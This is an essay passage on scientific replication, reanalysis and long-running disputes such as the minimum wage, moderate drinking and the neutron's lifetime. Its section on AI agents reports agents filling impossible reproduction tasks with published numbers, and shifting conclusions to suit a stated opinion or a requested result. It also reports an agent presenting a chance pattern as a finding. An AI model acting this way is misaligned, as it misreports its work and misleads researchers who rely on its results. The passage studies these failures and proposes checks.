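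Gilbert and colleagues also argued that a single replication is a poor test. In a separate project called Many Labs, about 36 laboratories each repeated the same studies, and 85% of the findings held up when the data were pooled. Gilbert and colleagues calculated that the rate would have dropped to 34% if each study had been repeated only once, as in the 2015 project. They concluded that the 2015 data were consistent with psychology being highly replicable.

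The project's members replied that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings but did not yet justify either. They also questioned the comparison of endorsed and unendorsed designs. An author who privately doubts a finding has a reason to withhold approval, so the unendorsed studies may have been weaker to begin with. Dealing with this confounding requires an experiment.

Many Labs 5, published by Charles Ebersole and colleagues in 2020, tested whether poor designs explained failed replications. It repeated ten studies whose original researchers had objected to the designs used to replicate them in 2015. Only one of the ten had replicated then. Ebersole's team revised the designs with help from expert reviewers, then ran the old and new versions side by side in several laboratories, with a median of nearly 1,300 participants per study. The median effect size (r) was 0.37 in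 the original studies, 0.04 with the old replication designs and 0.05 with the new ones. Bad replication designs therefore explain almost none of the gap for these ten studies.

Many Labs 2, from 2018, tested whether effects vary from place to place. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 28 findings with more than 15,000 people in 36 countries and territories, and 15 of them replicated. Most of the other 13 appeared nowhere, though they should have appeared in some places if local conditions were the usual reason for failure. This is strong evidence against culture as a general explanation for failed replications, but weaker evidence against change over time, because all the laboratories ran their studies in the same decade. An effect that was real in 1985 and has since disappeared would also have been missing everywhere.

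Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the original researchers thought mattered about Obama.

Replications find significant effects in the opposite direction from the original more often than chance can explain, which suggests that conditions do sometimes matter. If an effect doesn't exist, such a reversal should happen about 2.5% of the time. That would produce about three reversals among the SCORE claims that failed to replicate, but there were 24. In cancer biology there were 7 among 97 effects. Some reversals may reflect real differences in people or cells, and others may come from confounding or mistakes in one of the two studies.

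Gilbert's objection about statistical power is now much weaker, because SCORE's replications were large and only half succeeded. In cancer biology, the replications had enough power that about 87% should have succeeded if the original results were accurate, which is double the actual rate. The P-values of the failed replications there were spread roughly evenly, as expected if most of those effects didn't exist, rather than clustered just above the significance threshold.

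Still, SCORE's 99.6% is the power to detect an effect as large as the one originally reported. If the true effect is smaller, the power is lower. A replication with 545 participants, the median among SCORE papers with an r, will almost always detect a correlation of 0.25 but will detect one of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. If such a replication fails, it practically rules out an originally reported correlation of 0.25, but a smaller effect remains possible. If a correlation of 0.10 and no correlation were equally likely beforehand, the chance of a real effect after the failure is still about 27%.

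People also look harder for faults in a replication once they know its result. In one of the cancer studies, the team couldn't obtain all the original tumour cell lines, so it proposed substitutes from the same kind of cancer. The reviewers who approved the plan didn't object. When the drug's effect failed to appear, reviewers argued that the substitutes might be to blame and wanted the result labelled inconclusive. Errington and colleagues refused, though they mentioned the possibility in their paper. The reviewers could have been right, but someone would have to test the drug on both sets of cells to find out.

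### Predicting which findings will replicate

If experts could tell which findings would replicate, much of the expense of replication would be unnecessary. One way to collect their opinions is a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a study replicates. A price of 70 cents means the traders collectively put the chance at about 70%. In the 2018 project on *Nature* and *Science*, market prices implied that 63% of the experiments would replicate, and 62% did.

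*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports predictions for 3,000 papers by two teams in the SCORE program. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets. The other team, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates mathematically. In a comparison with 37 completed replications, the markets classified 73% correctly and repliCATS 68%.

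Both teams scored 0.76 on AUC, the chance that a claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. With only 37 replications, the margin of error on the 73% is about 14 percentage points either way. The Center for Open Science reports slightly higher figures of 76% and 78% for the two methods, using the metric most favourable to each. Zimmer reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications.

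A forecast that is right 73% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. In the foods example, a single test with 80% power multiplied them by 16. So the forecasts are informative, but much less so than even one decent study. Their advantage is scale, since the forecasters covered 3,000 papers and the replicators covered 164.

Machines were worse at predicting replication. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* describes three AI systems that SCORE's teams built, including a prediction market in which all the traders were programs. The teams designed them to predict what human experts would say about a claim. Their predictions matched the general spread of human opinion moderately well but couldn't distinguish the claims that replicated from those that didn't.

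The Center for Open Science then ran a three-round competition, open to anyone, to predict which claims would replicate. Teams' programs gave each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers scored these predictions with the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. In the first round, ten teams assessed 132 claims, and none beat 0.25. The organisers then released the outcomes for teams to train on. In the second round, all 15 teams beat 0.25 on 130 new claims. Of the claims the programs rated in the top fifth, 78% replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth.

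The third round was a harder test, with claims from the health behaviour project, whereas all the earlier ones had come from SCORE. Only 8 of the 15 teams beat 0.25. The programs could still rank claims, with 61% of their top fifth replicating and 29% of their bottom fifth, but their forecasts were too high for the claims they rated likely to replicate. The Center for Open Science suspects that the teams had become used to a replication rate above 50%, when the new rate was 46%. It also warns that 41 claims are too few for strong conclusions.

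These results probably overstate the programs' performance somewhat, because the organisers counted only each team's best model. Entering several models gives a team more chances of a lucky result, just as testing several compounds does for a laboratory that reports only the best one.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* says that automated prediction would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a practical way of evaluating research. A forecaster could reach 0.20 by sorting claims into two equal piles and giving those in one pile a 72% chance of replicating and those in the other 28%, if the piles then replicated at those rates. The target is modest, since SCORE's human experts are about that accurate.

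People and programs might also estimate replicability better together. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that markets with both human and artificial traders matched or beat purely artificial ones in all but a few cases. A comparison with human-only markets would be more useful, because SCORE's artificial market did so poorly.

Even imperfect forecasts could help people decide which studies to repeat. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) proposes this use for emergencies, when governments need to act on new research before anyone can repeat it. The value of repeating a study depends on how its claim will be used as well as on how likely it is to replicate. Testing a claim that has a 10% chance of replicating would change very little if no one plans to act on it. It would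 be much better to spend four years, or less if a faster study is possible, testing a claim that has a 50% chance and is about to determine a school closure policy.

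## Reanalysis of the same data by people and by AI agents

Reanalysis is the cheapest check on an empirical claim because it uses data that somebody has already collected. A second analyst can often rerun an existing study's analysis within a day, while a replication can take years. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of about $365 to reproduce a study from one of ten leading economics journals.

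Reanalysis is cheap because it skips data collection, but for the same reason it tests only the analysis. If interviewers invented half the answers in a survey, a hundred analysts could all get the same wrong result from it.

### Reproduction and robustness in SCORE

SCORE, whose teams replicated about half of the papers they retested, also covered reproduction and robustness. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers. They found shared data for 144 papers (24%) and obtained source data for 38 more. Without data, they could not try to reproduce the results of the other 70%.

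Of the 143 papers the team tested, about 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original P-value. Where the authors had shared both data and code, the Center for Open Science reports that 77% reproduced precisely and 91% approximately. Where the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census, the figures were 11% and 38%. Some of that gap may exist because careful researchers are more willing to share their code. The published number may also still be right when a rebuilt dataset gives a different one.

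In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 papers and had at least five analysts per claim reanalyse the original data in whatever way they thought best. About 74% of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion, 24% to no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% to the opposite effect. Effect sizes agreed less well, with only 34% of the reanalyses within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect and 57% within 0.20. Published analyses are therefore a better guide to whether an effect exists than to how large it is.

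### Many analysts, one dataset

Researchers have given a single dataset to many teams to analyze. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, describe the best-known case, in which Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same set of brain scans, and their conclusions also varied.

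Nate Breznau and colleagues asked 73 teams to use the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates of the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

| Country | Year | Immigrants, % of population | Support for welfare, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2006 | 5 | 70 |
| A | 2016 | 6 | 73 |
| B | 2006 | 15 | 60 |
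| B | 2016 | 18 | 62 |

One analyst fits a line through all four points. Because Country B has more immigrants and less support, the line falls by about 0.9 points of support for each extra percentage point of immigrants.

A second analyst objects that A and B differ in many other ways, such as wealth, and compares each country only with itself over time. Statisticians call this adding country fixed effects. Support rose in both countries as immigration rose, so the estimate becomes 0.9 points *more* support.

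A third analyst suspects that something else, perhaps a recession, raised support everywhere between 2006 and 2016, so she compares the two countries' changes. Immigration rose by 2 points more in B than in A, and support rose by 1 point less, so she estimates 0.5 points less support per point of immigration. Her method removes more confounding than the others, but it leaves her with very little data, and her estimate would still be wrong if B alone had cut its welfare budget.

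The real teams had many more choices. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examined a random 20 of the 73 teams. Half of these teams used fixed effects for both country and year, as the third analyst did. About 57% of their models measured immigration by the stock of immigrants living in a country, and most of the others by the flow of new arrivals. A quarter of the teams used only the 13 countries from an earlier study, and another quarter included Eastern Europe. The effect was significantly negative in 22% of the models, significantly positive in 19%, and not significant in the rest.

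The teams' beliefs may also have affected their results. Breznau's group at first found little connection between analysts' opinions and their results, but George Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the same material and found one. Teams opposed to immigration tended to report that it reduces support, while teams in favour of it tended to report the opposite.

### AI agents as reproducers

In 2024, the Institute for Replication held a series of "AI replication games". Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a published study, its data and its code. Some teams used no AI, others used ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the paper, data or code themselves.

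| | No AI | ChatGPT assisting | ChatGPT leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The differences in how many minor errors the teams found could be due to chance, but the teams without AI found significantly more major errors, which can affect a paper's claims. Teams with an AI assistant found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without one.

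The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Later systems are much better at reproduction. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested two coding agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. The agents got each paper's data and code, with the title and authors' names removed, and had no web access. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right. Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%, partly because it often couldn't get old code to run.

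These scores are weak evidence of whether the agents would catch a bad paper, because 211 of the 221 results were known to reproduce. The other ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents correctly reported this every time. But when the agents could also read the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%. When the prompt also asked for the results closest to the published ones, Claude Code scored 70% and Codex 60%. The agents had filled the gaps with numbers from the paper. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a journal can easily prevent this by withholding the paper's results from the agent and comparing the numbers afterwards.

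Researchers can also use agents to test how much shared code matters, by giving them the same paper with and without it. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had newer versions of both agents try to reproduce 72 coefficients from the study that Breznau's teams had built on. With the original code, the agents matched every coefficient. With only a description of the methods, they got the sign and significance right about 70 to 80% of the time but almost never matched the exact figures. The paper had left out several decisions, such as how to treat an income of 999,996, which was the survey's code for "no answer". The exercise also revealed a misprint, a coefficient marked as more significant than its test statistic allowed.

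### AI agents as analysts

When AI agents have to design the analysis themselves, they disagree much as people do. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes 150 agents, all running Anthropic models, that tested six hypotheses on the same New York Stock Exchange data. One hypothesis concerned trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it shrank by 4.6% a year. Both can be true. If people trade 5% fewer shares and the average price rises by 12%, dollar volume rises by about 6%.

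For some hypotheses, a single choice like this explained up to 95% of the variation between agents. For four of the six hypotheses, the middle half of the estimates spanned more than three times the typical standard error. A reader who saw only one agent's report, with its narrow confidence interval, could not have known how much the estimate depended on a definition.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) also tested whether an agent's results change when its instructions include an opinion. The researchers told some agents that they held a pro-immigration view and others that they held an anti-immigration view, and gave them all the same survey data. Each agent, running Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, fitted 100 models in ten rounds and then chose one to report. The instructions asked for rigour, and none asked for a particular result. The two groups nevertheless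 reported opposite effects of immigration on welfare support, with a gap 72% as large as the one between human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any relationship between immigration and welfare support.

According to the agents' logs, the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. One agent with the anti-immigration view saw a slightly negative estimate and took it as evidence for its view. An agent with the other view saw much the same estimate, suspected confounding between countries and added fixed effects for both country and survey year, as the third analyst did in the example above. The gap between the groups widened with each round, and again when the agents made their final choice of model.

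Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, using data from the same survey. Their prompt stated an anti-immigration belief, but the average estimates hardly moved. The newer models might explain why this result differed from Miao's, but a likelier explanation is that this experiment averaged all the estimates in a run. Miao's agents had to look at 100 results and pick one, which gave a stated belief more opportunity to influence the outcome.

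### Asking for a result

An explicit request for a particular result has a larger effect. In another experiment, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20 under neutral instructions. Codex went from 3 to 5. Skill at reproducing results evidently doesn't protect against this, since Claude Code had been better at it than Codex. *Intelligence Without Integrity* similarly distinguishes between an analyst's intelligence and integrity.

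Bertran and colleagues ran a larger test, with 4,946 analyses by four language models on three datasets, including the football one. Telling a model that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between models told that it was implausible and models encouraged to search for support. A second AI system audited every run, which reduced the effect but did not remove it. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of those with neutral instructions.

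An AI agent can report a misleading result even when nobody asks it for a particular answer. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes asking Claude Code for interesting patterns in a dataset on 100 people. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities (P = 0.019). Ten variables form 45 pairs, and if none of them were related, the smallest P-value would still be about 0.02 on average.

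Researchers can also try different AI models and prompts in search of a significant result. Many now use language models to label texts, for example as hostile or friendly, and then test hypotheses on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that, with seven good models and a set of prompts to choose from, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference for about 70% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference.

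### Cheap checking and cheap selection

Agents can now rerun shared code cheaply enough for journals to check every paper that has a replication package. The evidence that they can find errors is weaker. In the 2024 games, AI help reduced the number of major errors found, and learning whether that has changed would require repeating the games with current agents.

A researcher could use the same agents to try many analyses cheaply and publish only the best one. An analysis by one of Miao's agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a hundred would cost $168. The published analysis can also look sound. A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the agents' reports, and in 78% of a sample, most human reviewers found none, even though the reports contradicted each other.

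Routine robustness checks might catch an analysis that someone picked from a hundred. Routine reproduction doesn't, because such an analysis will reproduce perfectly. For about $34, a journal could have 20 agents analyse an author's data and see where the author's result falls among theirs. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value, which is the chance that a reasonable analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. When they applied it to Breznau's human teams, 13.5% of the analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range.

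Some of that excess may be selective reporting, but some may come from choices that agents rarely make. *When AI Analysts Disagree* reports that human researchers have proposed some choices that none of its 150 agents came up with, and the agents in the immigration experiment seldom included Eastern Europe. An unusual analysis can also be the best one. If most agents overlooked the meaning of 999,996, an analyst who noticed it and handled it correctly would get an extreme m-value.

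### Preregistration and held-out data

Preregistration means committing to an analysis, and usually publishing the plan, before seeing the results. It is meant to prevent practices like those of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University, which reanalysed its data until it found something significant. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports that journals retracted eighteen of the laboratory's papers.

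Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet. With a public dataset, a researcher can privately run many analyses and then preregister the one whose result they like best. The preprint's title suggests that studies using a language model as a measuring tool can avoid this problem if researchers commit to a model that hasn't been released yet, since they can't have tried it.

Someone other than the agent needs to set the decision rule and apply it, because the agent's own plan is a weak substitute. In the experiment where Claude Code declared support in 18 of 20 runs, 12 of its plans gave no rule for deciding. At least 10 of those runs ended in support, but so did at least six of the eight runs whose plans stated a rule. In one run, the agent acknowledged that the conclusion depended on the choice of summary, then used a looser rule than its own main analysis required.

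Held-out data protect against chance findings even when nobody planned the analysis in advance. The data owner sets aside half the records, lets analysts explore the rest freely, and allows one test of the winning claim on the held-out half. A pattern that arose by chance has only a 2.5% chance of being significant again in the same direction. Testing on half the data reduces statistical power, for example from 80% to about 50%. The held-out half must also stay closed to further tests, because analysts who try one idea after another on it will eventually find something by chance there too.

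Neither held-out data nor preregistration can settle which analysis is right. Held-out data would probably show the dollar value of trading going up and the number of shares traded going down, as the first half of the data did. Researchers following a preregistered plan would report only one of these measures, so they would still have to decide which one their question is about.

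## Scientific questions that stay contested for decades

Some questions have stayed open for thirty years or more, even though researchers have repeated the studies, reanalysed the data and collected far more of it. The obstacle differs from question to question. Economists still disagree about whether minimum wages reduce employment, and epidemiologists about whether a daily glass of wine protects the heart. Physicists have two precise values for the neutron's lifetime that don't agree. Neurologists dispute how much the protein amyloid contributes to Alzheimer's disease.

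### The minimum wage

In the simplest economic model, employers hire fewer people when a law makes labour more expensive. But employers who face little competition for workers can hold down both wages and hiring, and IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of minimum wages* explains that in this situation a minimum wage can sometimes raise employment. Since theory doesn't predict whether a minimum wage will raise or lower employment, economists have to measure its effect.

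On 1 April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase. The average New Jersey restaurant went from 20.4 full-time workers (counting two part-timers as one) to 21.0, and the average Pennsylvania restaurant from 23.3 to 21.2. Subtracting the Pennsylvania change from the New Jersey change, a method economists call difference-in-differences, gives a gain of 2.7 workers, or 13%. Most of this estimated gain comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends on the assumption that employment in New Jersey would have fallen by the same amount without the increase.

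Neumark and Wascher, in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, collected payroll records for the same episode. For comparable restaurants, the survey data implied a 17.6% rise in employment, while the payroll data implied a 4.6% fall. Card and Krueger (1998), in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, replied that some firms in the payroll sample reported weekly and others every two weeks or monthly, and that these groups had very different trends. After adjusting for this, they found no difference between the two states in the growth of hours worked.

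Economists now have hundreds of minimum wage increases to study, and they still disagree. Dube's *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* compares 30 US states that raised their minimum after 2013 with 20 that stayed at the federal $7.25. By 2023–2025, restaurant pay had grown 7.7% more in the states with increases. Restaurant jobs per resident had grown 0.3% more, give or take 3.3 points. Comparing only neighbouring counties across state borders gave a change in jobs of −0.5%.

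Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, object to counting jobs per resident. If a state loses 1% of its jobs and 1% of its people move away to find work, the ratio stays the same. In 2019, Doruk Cengiz, Dube and two colleagues had concluded from 138 state minimum wage increases between 1979 and 2016 that minimum wages don't eliminate jobs. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez reanalysed the same increases, dividing jobs by a fixed population instead of the current one. They also tried weighting every state equally, so that a few large states wouldn't dominate the results.

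| Estimated change in total employment | Current population | Fixed population |
|---|---|---|
| Larger states count for more | −0.1% (not significant) | −0.6% |
| All states count equally | +0.1% (not significant) | −1.3% |

Their objection is sound if minimum wages drive people away. But people also leave California for Texas because housing is cheaper there, and holding the population fixed then makes the minimum wage look responsible for jobs that moved with them. The −1.3% estimate is also suspicious because nearly two-thirds of it comes from jobs that pay at least $5 an hour more than the new minimum. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez point out that a minimum wage can put whole firms out of business, which eliminates better-paid jobs too. The states that raised their minimum may also have been growing more slowly anyway. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's evidence on restaurants is stronger, with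 losses of 0.9% to 2.0% whichever population they used.

California provided a more extreme test in April 2024, when it raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) reports the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in a group's employment divided by the percentage change in its average wage. At an elasticity of −1, job losses would cancel the whole pay rise. An ordinary comparison gave −0.19, and reweighting the comparison group to match California's earlier path gave −0.04. Dube estimates that wages rose by about 7%, so these elasticities imply job losses of about 1.3% and 0.3%.

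*Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025, since revised) used the same two government datasets and estimated an employment loss of about 3.5% after two years. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, used private payroll data and records of restaurant visits and found no loss. Each estimate depends on a guess about what would have happened in California without the law, which nobody can observe.

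Even reviews of minimum wage research seem to conflict. The Economic Policy Institute's *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss* cites a review by Dube and Ben Zipperer in support of its title. Neumark and Shirley reviewed the US literature and found mostly negative effects. Both can be right, because a study with an own-wage elasticity of −0.1 counts as "little job loss" in one review and as negative in the other. The disagreement is also smaller than the rhetoric suggests. If California's fast-food wages rose by 7% and employment fell by 3.5%, the workers' total earnings still rose by about 3%, although those who lost their jobs did not share in the gain.

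### Moderate drinking

In many studies, people who have about one drink a day live longer than people who don't drink. Alcohol may protect the heart, or the non-drinkers may include people who quit because they were ill. Suppose 800 lifelong abstainers have a 10% chance of dying during a study, and 200 former drinkers who quit for health reasons have a 20% chance. The combined death rate for these non-drinkers is 12%. Moderate drinkers with a 10% death rate will then appear to have a 17% lower risk, even if alcohol has no effect.

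Researchers can avoid this error by comparing drinkers only with lifelong abstainers, but they still disagree about the effects of moderate drinking. In 2023, Jinhui Zhao and colleagues pooled 107 studies of 4.8 million people. After adjusting for weaknesses in the studies, they found a 7% lower death rate among light drinkers, which was not statistically significant. In December 2024, a panel of the US National Academies concluded with moderate certainty that moderate drinkers have a 16% lower death rate than lifelong abstainers. A month later, a separate draft report for the US government added up alcohol's effects on individual diseases and injuries. It estimated that people who have just over seven drinks a week have a 1 in 1,000 lifetime risk of dying from alcohol.

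A difference of 7% or even 16% is small enough that confounding could produce it. Lifelong abstainers are often poorer than moderate drinkers, and some have had poor health since childhood. People also underreport how much they drink. Surveys typically account for only about half of the alcohol that shops and bars sell, so some people who report one drink a day are having two. Surveying more people would not fix either problem.

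Genetics offers a way around some of the problems with comparing drinkers and abstainers. Many people in East Asia carry a gene variant that makes them flush and feel sick when they drink, so they drink less. Parents pass on such variants at random, which makes carriers and non-carriers similar in most other ways. In 2019, Iona Millwood and colleagues used this to study about 160,000 Chinese adults. Men who said they drank moderately had fewer strokes than abstainers, as in the older studies. But when the team compared men by how much they would be expected to drink based on their genes, the risk of stroke rose steadily with alcohol. The women hardly drank, and the variants made no difference to their risk, which suggests that the variants affect stroke only through drinking.

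The genetic results are good evidence that moderate drinking doesn't prevent strokes. They showed no clear effect on heart attacks in either direction, so a small benefit or a small harm is still possible.

A randomised trial would be better, but it is hard to run. If 10% of abstainers died during the trial and moderate drinking lowered that to 9.3%, investigators would need about 28,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Participants would know which group they were in, and many wouldn't follow their instructions for the whole trial. The US National Institutes of Health started a trial for 7,800 people but cancelled it in 2018, after an inquiry found that staff had sought money from the alcohol industry. A Spanish trial that began in 2024 is intended to follow about 10,000 drinkers for four years, with half advised to abstain and half to drink moderately.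 Its investigators are counting several illnesses as well as deaths, because there would be too few deaths to detect a difference from those alone.

### The lifetime of the neutron

Physicists can randomise, repeat and calibrate far more easily than epidemiologists, but they still have disputes that last decades. One is over how long a neutron survives outside an atomic nucleus before it decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, which takes about 15 minutes on average. In a bottle experiment, physicists trap very slow neutrons and count how many are left after various times. In a beam experiment, they send neutrons through a detector and count the protons from those that decay on the way. *Neutron lifetime puzzle and Dicke coherence in spontaneous decays* (2026) gives the averages as 878.4 ± 0.5 seconds for bottles and 888.0 ± 2.0 seconds for beams.

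The 9.6-second gap is 4.6 times its standard error. If the stated errors were right and both methods measured the same thing, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 240,000 tries. Running the same experiments for longer would reduce the random error but would not explain the gap.

A small error in either method would be enough to explain the disagreement. Suppose a beam detector holds 878,400 neutrons at any moment and 1,000 of them decay each second, so the true lifetime is 878.4 seconds. If the detector misses 11 of every 1,000 protons these decays produce, physicists will calculate a lifetime of 888 seconds. Protons could escape detection by picking up an electron from stray gas. *Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with cold neutron beam at J-PARC* (2024) notes that physicists consider this effect negligible, but *Detection of molecular hydrogen in a neutron beam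 lifetime experiment* (2025) gives reason to keep checking for it. Bottle experiments could make the lifetime look too short if neutrons leak out or the walls absorb them.

Both methods could also be accurate. If about 1% of neutrons decay into unknown particles without producing a proton, those decays would reduce the number of neutrons in a bottle but would not be counted in a beam experiment. *Fundamental Nuclear and Particle Physics At Neutron Sources* (2025) notes that experiments have excluded some versions of this idea.

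Two newer measurements favour the bottle value.

| Method | What the physicists measure | Lifetime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | Neutrons that remain | 878.4 ± 0.5 |
| Beam, older experiments | Protons from decays | 888.0 ± 2.0 |
| Beam, J-PARC in Japan | Electrons from decays | 877.2, give or take about 4 |
| Early universe | Helium left from the Big Bang | 873.0 ± 6.3 |

If decays that left no proton explained the gap, J-PARC should also have measured about 888 seconds, because such decays would leave no electron either. Its lower value suggests that the older beam experiments miss some protons. The evidence isn't conclusive, because J-PARC differs from those experiments by only 2.3 standard errors. The helium estimate, from *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026), has completely different sources of error, but it assumes that the standard theory of the early universe is right.

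Astronomers have a similar dispute about the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding. In *The Local Distance Network*, Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025) combined many ways of measuring distances to galaxies and got 73.50 ± 0.81 kilometres per second for every 3.26 million light-years. Predictions from the oldest light in the universe give 67.24 ± 0.35. The gap is 7.1 standard errors, and it barely changed when Casertano's group left out either of the two main kinds of star it used. If the distances are right, the standard model of the universe, which the predictions assume, is probably wrong.

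Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026), in *TDCOSMO 2026*, measured the Hubble constant without those stars. When a galaxy bends the light of a more distant object, the light reaches Earth along several paths at different times, and astronomers can work out distances from the delays. The group hid the result from itself until the analysis was finished, so nobody could adjust the method to get a preferred value. The result was 71.1, with an error of about 2.4. That is about one standard error below the local value and 1.7 above the prediction, so it can't settle the disagreement between them. The group expects to halve its error with more observations.

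### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins saw a circle, which he called the experimenters' regress, in disputes like the one over the neutron. Scientists know that an instrument works because it gives the right answer. When they disagree about the right answer, they need a working instrument to find it, but they can't tell which instrument works. According to Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Collins concluded that scientists break the circle by an agreement that comes from outside the experiment.

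Collins's main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed around 1970 that he had detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. Six other experiments found none. No one had ever detected such a wave before, so no one knew exactly what a working detector should register. Critics could say that Weber's signals were false, and he could reply that their detectors weren't good enough. Collins argued that experiments alone couldn't have settled the dispute, and that physicists' careers and interests helped to end it.

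The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin disagrees, and sets out his case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he co-wrote. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their detectors and could pick them up, while Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. The critics also exchanged data, and found no waves when they tried Weber's method on their own results. Weber admitted that a programming error had created false signals. He had also reported matching signals from two detectors when the data had been taken four hours apart.

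Franklin is more convincing than Collins on this case. Collins objected that a detector might respond to an artificial pulse and not to a gravitational wave, or vice versa. That is true in principle, and no formal rule forced physicists to reject Weber's claim. But the critics had also searched for pulses of a different shape, and Weber's errors were reasons to distrust him whatever a real wave looked like. Physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015, and those waves were far too weak for Weber's equipment to have registered.

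The regress is a more serious problem for measuring the neutron's lifetime. No laboratory has neutrons with a known lifetime to test its equipment on. Physicists can calibrate the parts, such as the proton detector, but not the whole experiment. That makes methods with different weaknesses, like counting electrons, especially valuable. As a partial substitute for calibration, economists can check whether employment in two groups of states moved together before a minimum wage increase, though this doesn't prove it would have continued to without the increase.

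### The amyloid hypothesis

Clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which dates from the early 1990s, this build-up starts the disease. The best early evidence was genetic. People in some families inherit mutations that increase harmful forms of amyloid-beta, and they develop Alzheimer's unusually young. A rare mutation that reduces amyloid-beta seems to protect people.

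If the amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease is right, removing amyloid should help patients. For about two decades, drugs designed to do this repeatedly failed in large trials. Supporters answered that the patients were already too ill, or that the drugs removed too little amyloid. Critics saw these answers as excuses, which the Duhem-Quine problem always allows because a failed test can be blamed on a background assumption instead of the hypothesis. But the answers did imply a testable prediction, that a drug which cleared most of the amyloid early enough would slow the disease.

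Two antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain have since passed that test, though not by much. In its main trial, lecanemab slowed decline by 27% over 18 months, and donanemab slowed it by 29% over about the same time, according to BioSpace (2026). The differences from placebo were 0.45 and 0.7 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. A 27% slowing means that after 18 months, patients on lecanemab were about where the placebo group had been five months earlier.

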